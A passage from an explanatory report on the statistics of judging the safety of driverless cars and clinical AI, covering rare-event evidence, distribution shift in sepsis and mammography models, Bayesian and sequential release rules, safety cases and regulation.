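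Some stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote workers who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars can't move until others do.

A similar failure hit Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. At least 100 cars stopped in the road because of what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

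For fleet-wide failures, the relevant measure of exposure is closer to years of operation in each city than to miles driven. A fleet ten times as large drives ten times as far, but it does not experience ten times as many citywide blackouts. A company that had run for six years without a fleet-wide failure that caused crashes could conclude, by the rule of three, only that such failures happen less than once every two years on average. Each failure would also affect more cars as the fleet grew.

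### Cruise's first million miles

In September 2023, Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with the ride-hail baseline that Flannagan and colleagues had measured in San Francisco. It reported 65% fewer collisions than human drivers and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. At the baseline rates, that means about 23 collisions instead of 65, and about three with a meaningful risk of injury instead of 12.

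A few weeks later, on October 2, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

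The earlier comparison could still have been correct about ordinary collisions, because twelve expected events are enough to detect a large reduction. But the record was far too short to assess severe crashes. At San Francisco's human rate of 0.31 serious or fatal crashes per million miles, a fleet only as safe as people would have a 73% chance of driving a million miles without one.

Cruise's recall report later estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million-mile record would have only a 1% to 10% chance of including such a crash. The estimate implies that the fault would have added serious crashes at 3% to 32% of the human rate, so it alone would not have made Cruise's cars more dangerous than people. Cruise lost its service because of a failure that its average could not have revealed, and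 because regulators stopped trusting its account of that failure.

### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Hospitals have also encountered distribution shift, often because they bought software its developer had tested elsewhere. External validation means testing a model on patients from places not involved in its development.

The best-known example is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of medical records software, developed it from about 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

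Researchers in Michigan measured the chance that Epic's model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It also raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

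Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the Michigan figure was only 0.62 to 0.64. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients. Epic used billing codes to define sepsis in its development data, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria.

Results also vary between hospitals that share an owner. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons et al., 2023) tested the Epic model at nine hospitals in one network and found that the same measure ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. A single average for the network would have hidden the hospitals where the model was barely better than guessing.

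The model also depends on what clinicians do. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that it scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It scored 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to 0.5 when they counted only those made before clinicians ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore seems to come from detecting that clinicians are already worried. If they began waiting for the alarm before ordering tests, the model would lose some of the information it relies on.

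Equipment can cause the same kind of problem. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries et al., 2023) tested a commercial AI system on three years of mammograms from a British screening program. At the developer's threshold, the system would have recalled 48% of the women for more tests, compared with about 5% in the actual service. Choosing a new threshold for the site reduced this to 13%. When the program upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the AI's recall rate roughly tripled, although the AI had not changed.

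*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 81% performed at least slightly worse on outside data. For 24%, the drop was at least 0.10 on the 0.5-to-1 scale. About a fifth showed no drop, so a hospital cannot assume that every algorithm's performance will fall by the same amount.

### Remedies and their cost in statistical power

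Separate estimates for each condition keep a good result in one from hiding a bad result in another, but each estimate is based on fewer events. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Austin or Atlanta, a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta over the same distances. A fleet no safer than people would have none 3% of the time in Austin and 15% of the time in Atlanta, so the Atlanta result is weak evidence that Waymo is safer there.

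Reweighting keeps all the data but adjusts the share of miles in each condition to match the share expected in future. If some conditions are scarce in the record, the estimate then depends heavily on a few events. For example, a company might want to predict its fleet's crash rate in a city where 20% of miles are in snow, when only 1% of the fleet's 100 million recorded miles were. Reweighting would count each snowy mile 20 times and every other mile 0.81 times. If crash rates are similar in snow and in other conditions, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 22 million miles in the new city. If the record had no snowy miles, reweighting could not account for the effect of snow.

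Discounting old data gives recent performance more influence, but it also limits how much evidence a fleet can accumulate. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles every week, and analysts halve the weight of a mile every three months. However long the fleet operates, its record is worth only about 150 million miles. At Waymo's rates, that would include about 100 injury crashes and fewer than two serious ones. People would have had about 31 serious crashes over the same distance, so the record would be enough to show that the fleet's serious crash rate is far below the human baseline. But at the national rate, people would have had only 2.6 fatal crashes. The rule of three requires at least three, so even a fleet that never killed anyone could never show a lower fatal crash rate this way.

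Testing again after every update avoids relying on results from old versions, but it takes the most work when the outcome is a rare event such as a crash. Testing a specific behavior takes much less. If a car met 300 staged school buses and remained stopped for all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1% per encounter, after perhaps a few weeks of work. A hospital could notice within a day or two that an AI's recall rate had tripled, but checking that it still detects 90% of cancers, to within 5 percentage points, would take about 140 cancers, or roughly 23,000 women at six cancers per 1,000.

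Targeted tests find only the failures that someone thinks to test for. Waymo's school bus fault came from a change to how its cars predicted other road users' behavior, not from a change to the rules for buses. A company that retested only the features it had deliberately changed could easily have missed it.

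## Combining prior evidence with monitored release

No company can build a long driving record for every software version before releasing it, so the decision to release a version also depends on design reviews, simulations and the record of earlier versions. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the new version's short driving record, and releasing the system in stages limits the harm if the combined estimate is wrong.

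### Two priors and one clean record

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible event rates that describes what the analyst believes before seeing new data. For counts of rare events, analysts often use a gamma distribution because it is easy to update. Its density at an event rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. After x events in n miles, the updated distribution, or posterior, is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n in place of b. The prior therefore has roughly the effect of an earlier record with a events in b miles.

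Suppose two analysts both expect a new fleet to match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on average. The first is very unsure and sets a at 0.5 and b at 46 million miles. The second is more confident in that figure and sets a at 2 and b at 183 million miles. After the fleet drives 150 million miles without a death, the first analyst is 96% sure that the fleet's death rate is below the human rate, but the second is only 88% sure. If a regulator required 95%, the fleet would pass only under the first analyst's prior.

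The less certain analyst needs 130 million miles to reach 95%, while the other needs 252 million. The less certain analyst started with a 25% chance that the death rate was at least 90% below the human one, and the other started with 2%. A record with no deaths is most likely when the death rate is very low, so it raises confidence faster for an analyst who gave very low rates more weight at the start.

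Nothing in the record shows which prior is right. Even two standard priors meant to assume as little as possible give different requirements. A uniform prior requires 275 million miles, the same as RAND's zero-failure calculation, while the Jeffreys prior requires about 176 million. The choice would hardly matter with 100 deaths in the record, but it can determine the result when events are rare.

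### The worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and colleagues at City, University of London helped develop, the analyst states a few beliefs they can defend instead of choosing a complete prior. Of the priors that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their analyst has a stated confidence θ that the fleet's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The analyst also accepts that the rate cannot be below one death per 10^15 miles, since a tire or engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

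For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate exactly equal to the goal. It puts the rest just above the human rate p, where an unsafe fleet is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles, the confidence C that the fleet is at least as safe as people satisfies

C/(1 − C) = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

The left side is the odds that the fleet is safe enough, which must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The table assumes a goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the other results follow from the formula.

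| Prior confidence that the fleet meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

At 90% prior confidence, the method requires about 69 million miles, 206 million fewer than RAND's 275 million. Almost all of that reduction comes from the prior belief that the cars are probably 100 times safer than people. The driving itself only raises the analyst's confidence from 90% to 95%. If the analyst were 90% sure only that the death rate was half the human one, the method would require 137 million miles. For a goal 20% below the human rate, it would require 343 million, more than RAND's figure.

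Justifying the 90% is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They also point to simple backup systems that can stop the car and are easier to verify than machine learning. But few driverless systems have been in use long enough to estimate that fraction, and experts have been badly wrong about other software. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket passed its reviews with a control system that was certain to destroy it.

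With the same 90% belief, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in RAND's calculation. Once a death has occurred, the worst prior assumes that a fleet meeting the goal would be almost perfect, so a death would be very unlikely unless the fleet missed the goal. An analyst who could justify a more detailed prior would need fewer miles.

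The method can also carry evidence over to a new city or software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the analyst is 99% sure that the new version is no more dangerous. The new version then needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the analyst is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than a fresh start would take, but only because a fresh start assumes 90% confidence that the new version itself meets the goal.

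An analyst can be cautious about one part of a calculation and still get an overconfident result. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records of a safety monitor's failures that don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. They found that even an analyst who tries to use such records conservatively can be dangerously overconfident.

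### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release starts with a few cars or patients and expands as evidence accumulates. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, doctors check less as the number of renewals grows. The statistical question is how much more use a clean record can justify.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a "confidence horizon", the amount of future use for which the chance of a mishap stays acceptably low. If engineers are 92% sure before the first trip that a system has no dangerous faults, a record without mishaps supports 95% confidence that there will be none over five times as much use as the system has had so far, so most of that confidence comes from before the system was used.

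A growing fleet shortens this horizon because it accumulates driving faster. If the number of cars rises at a steady rate, a first year without a mishap justifies only about 17 more months of driving. In one example, production quadruples after five years and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. The method suits a driverless crane in a factory, which may never have a mishap, better than a large fleet on public roads, because one mishap ends the argument and a large fleet will eventually have one even if it is much safer than people.

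### A worked stopping rule

A company therefore also needs a rule for what to do when crashes happen, and it should fix the rule before release. Suppose it installs new software on part of its fleet. Earlier versions had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and it wants to know whether the new version has doubled that rate. Let m be the number of crashes expected at the old rate and x the number that happen. The record is then

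L = 2^x e^(−m)

times as probable under the doubled rate as under the old one. Each crash doubles L, and driving without a crash slowly lowers it. The company withdraws the software if L reaches 20 and installs it on more cars if L falls to 1/20. This is a version of Wald's sequential test.

The rule stays valid however often the company checks. If a version leaves the crash rate unchanged, L behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars, so the company has at most a 5% chance of withdrawing that version. By the same reasoning, a version that doubles the crash rate has at most a 5% chance of being released to more cars.

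| Miles on the new version | Crashes expected at the old rate | Withdraw at | Expand at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.3 | 7 or more | Too early |
| 5 million | 3.4 | 10 or more | 0 |
| 10 million | 6.7 | 14 or more | 5 or fewer |
| 20 million | 13.4 | 24 or more | 15 or fewer |

On average, the rule takes about 12 million miles to withdraw a version that doubles the crash rate, and about 14 million to clear one that leaves it unchanged. It would withdraw a version ten times as dangerous after about six crashes, in under a million miles. A version that raised crashes by 20% would usually pass, since its crash rate would be closer to the old rate than to double that rate.

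Installing the software on fewer cars does not reduce the number of crashes needed to detect a problem. A version that doubles the injury crash rate causes about eight extra injury crashes before withdrawal, whether it runs on the whole fleet or a tenth of it. If the whole fleet drives 4 million miles a week, those crashes would be spread over three weeks in a full release and seven months in a release to a tenth of the fleet. The smaller release would give engineers more time to investigate each crash, and they might find the fault before the count reached the limit for withdrawal.

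The example assumes that the old rate is known and that both versions drive in similar conditions. A company can drop both assumptions by randomly choosing which cars get the new version and comparing the two groups. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential test for this kind of comparison, which software companies use to catch faulty updates before they reach all users.

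No such rule works for deaths, because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 275 million miles before the same rule could exclude a death rate twice the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Instead of relying on a rate, a company can commit to stopping after one event of a chosen kind, such as hitting a pedestrian the car failed to detect, until engineers investigate and find the cause.

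### What a safety case adds

Companies usually combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a robotaxi service will be at least as safe as careful drivers in a particular city. To support it, the company uses design analysis to argue that engineers have found the main hazards, simulation to argue that the car handles them, and operating data to argue that ordinary crashes are rare. A monitoring plan sets out what the company will do if one of these claims turns out to be wrong.

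Betschinske and colleagues describe how to combine prior evidence with monitored release under ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. For example, an emergency braking system might brake needlessly, which could cause a rear-end crash. Engineers first set a limit, such as requiring that needless braking happen no more often than rear-end crashes among human drivers. This limit is strict because most needless braking causes no crash. The engineers then look for conditions that trigger needless braking, test the known ones, drive on real roads to find others, and keep checking its estimated rate after release.

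Conservative Bayesian inference can connect prior evidence to monitored release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses confidence from earlier evidence as the prior, which determines how many more test miles the car needs. The template requires testing on the software version that the claim covers, so each new version needs some road testing of its own.

Critics of safety cases focus on the chance that the argument is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives the example of new airliner models that have all passed certification. If 90% of them have an accident risk of one in 10 million per flight, but 10% have a risk of one in 100, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the wrongly certified models, so making the good models even safer would barely reduce it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo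 and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments proved badly wrong.

Closely monitored use without surprises reduces this doubt, which is another reason to release in stages. Backup systems reduce it less than they seem to, because their success depends on which dangerous situations the main software creates. Engineers therefore cannot test a backup once and assume it will work equally well in every car.

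### What authorities require

None of the driving rules below makes a company show statistically, before release, that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

| Rules | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Test of whether the vehicle drives safely and legally | Yearly review of fleet safety, investigations and sanctions |
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety case, tests and an audit of the company's safety management | Monitoring and incident reports |
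| US federal | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| California | Separate permits for testing and for public service | The state can restrict or suspend service |
| US medical devices | Often, evidence of similarity to a device already on sale | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to improve road safety overall. This is a higher standard than average human driving. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. The consultation on them closed in September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

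The draft has no numerical target. The government explains that early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, and crash rates will be known too late to guide the first approval. Examiners would instead look at behavior, such as how a car anticipates hazards and treats cyclists. The government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers, but a car could pass every behavioral test and still have a rare, deadly fault. Any comparison with people would have to use similar places and unimpaired, attentive drivers, whose crash rate nobody has measured directly.

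The UN's vehicle standards forum approved two sets of rules for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026. One is a global technical regulation, which countries must write into their own law before it binds manufacturers. The other is Regulation 185, for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December, because the notice issued on July 30 gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

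Regulation 185 also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this is a general concept, and manufacturers must explain how they apply it. They can choose among several methods, and the guidance does not presume that any is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with evidence that is not comparable.

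US federal law has long let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so federal regulators mostly act after release. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did over how Waymo's vehicles behaved around school buses. California controls release more directly. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* reports that in June 2025, 30 companies had permits to test with a safety driver and only six had permits to test without one. The state can also withdraw part of a permission, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

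Medical regulators face the same shortage of evidence about rare harms. For most AI devices to reach the US market, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which seldom requires a trial large enough to measure deaths. Manufacturers can also update a device's software without applying again if the regulator has approved in advance a plan that describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them.

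### The dispute over waiting

Waiting for better evidence allows avoidable harm if the system really is safer than people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated that harm by comparing a policy of releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model covered 500 scenarios.

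In the long term, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions studied, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions. The largest savings take decades because self-driving cars have to become both common and much safer. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers drove a tenth of US miles, they would prevent only about 390 of the roughly 39,000 yearly deaths. If they were 80% safer and drove half of all miles, they would prevent about 15,700.

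The comparison assumes that someone can tell when cars have become 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% lower death rate takes about 51 billion miles, which no company could drive before release. A regulator would therefore have to act on a belief that might be wrong. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the cars are 10% safer and a 30% chance that they are 50% more dangerous. Releasing them would then raise expected deaths per mile by 8%. Staged release would limit that harm, because a 50% rise in injury crashes would show up long before the cars were common.

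Other objections would apply even if the death rate were known. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues against judging driverless cars by total harm alone and brings in legal and ethical considerations. One of these is consent, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to be near a robotaxi. Supporters of early release can answer that pedestrians never agreed to share the street with drunk drivers either, and that the people who die during a delay did not agree to the delay.

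Koopman's objection that a fleet could shift risk onto pedestrians is harder to answer that way. Britain has addressed it in draft principles under which companies should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, even if total deaths fall.

An early disaster could also delay the technology longer than a cautious release would. Five years of cars that are 10% safer and drive a tenth of US miles would save about 2,000 lives. If a public backlash then delayed the much safer and more widely used cars that would follow by a single year, about 15,700 more people would die. On these figures, early release would lose more lives than it saved if it raised the chance of such a backlash by more than about 13 percentage points. Nobody knows how likely such a backlash is. Cruise's service ended after one badly handled crash, but Waymo kept expanding afterward.

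Waymo's record is also evidence against the idea that self-driving cars must be widely used before they can become much safer. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving the same distance, after covering less than 0.01% of the miles that Americans drive in a year. Still, if such a fleet's death rate were 80% below the human rate, keeping it small would lead to about nine more deaths for every billion miles that people drove instead.
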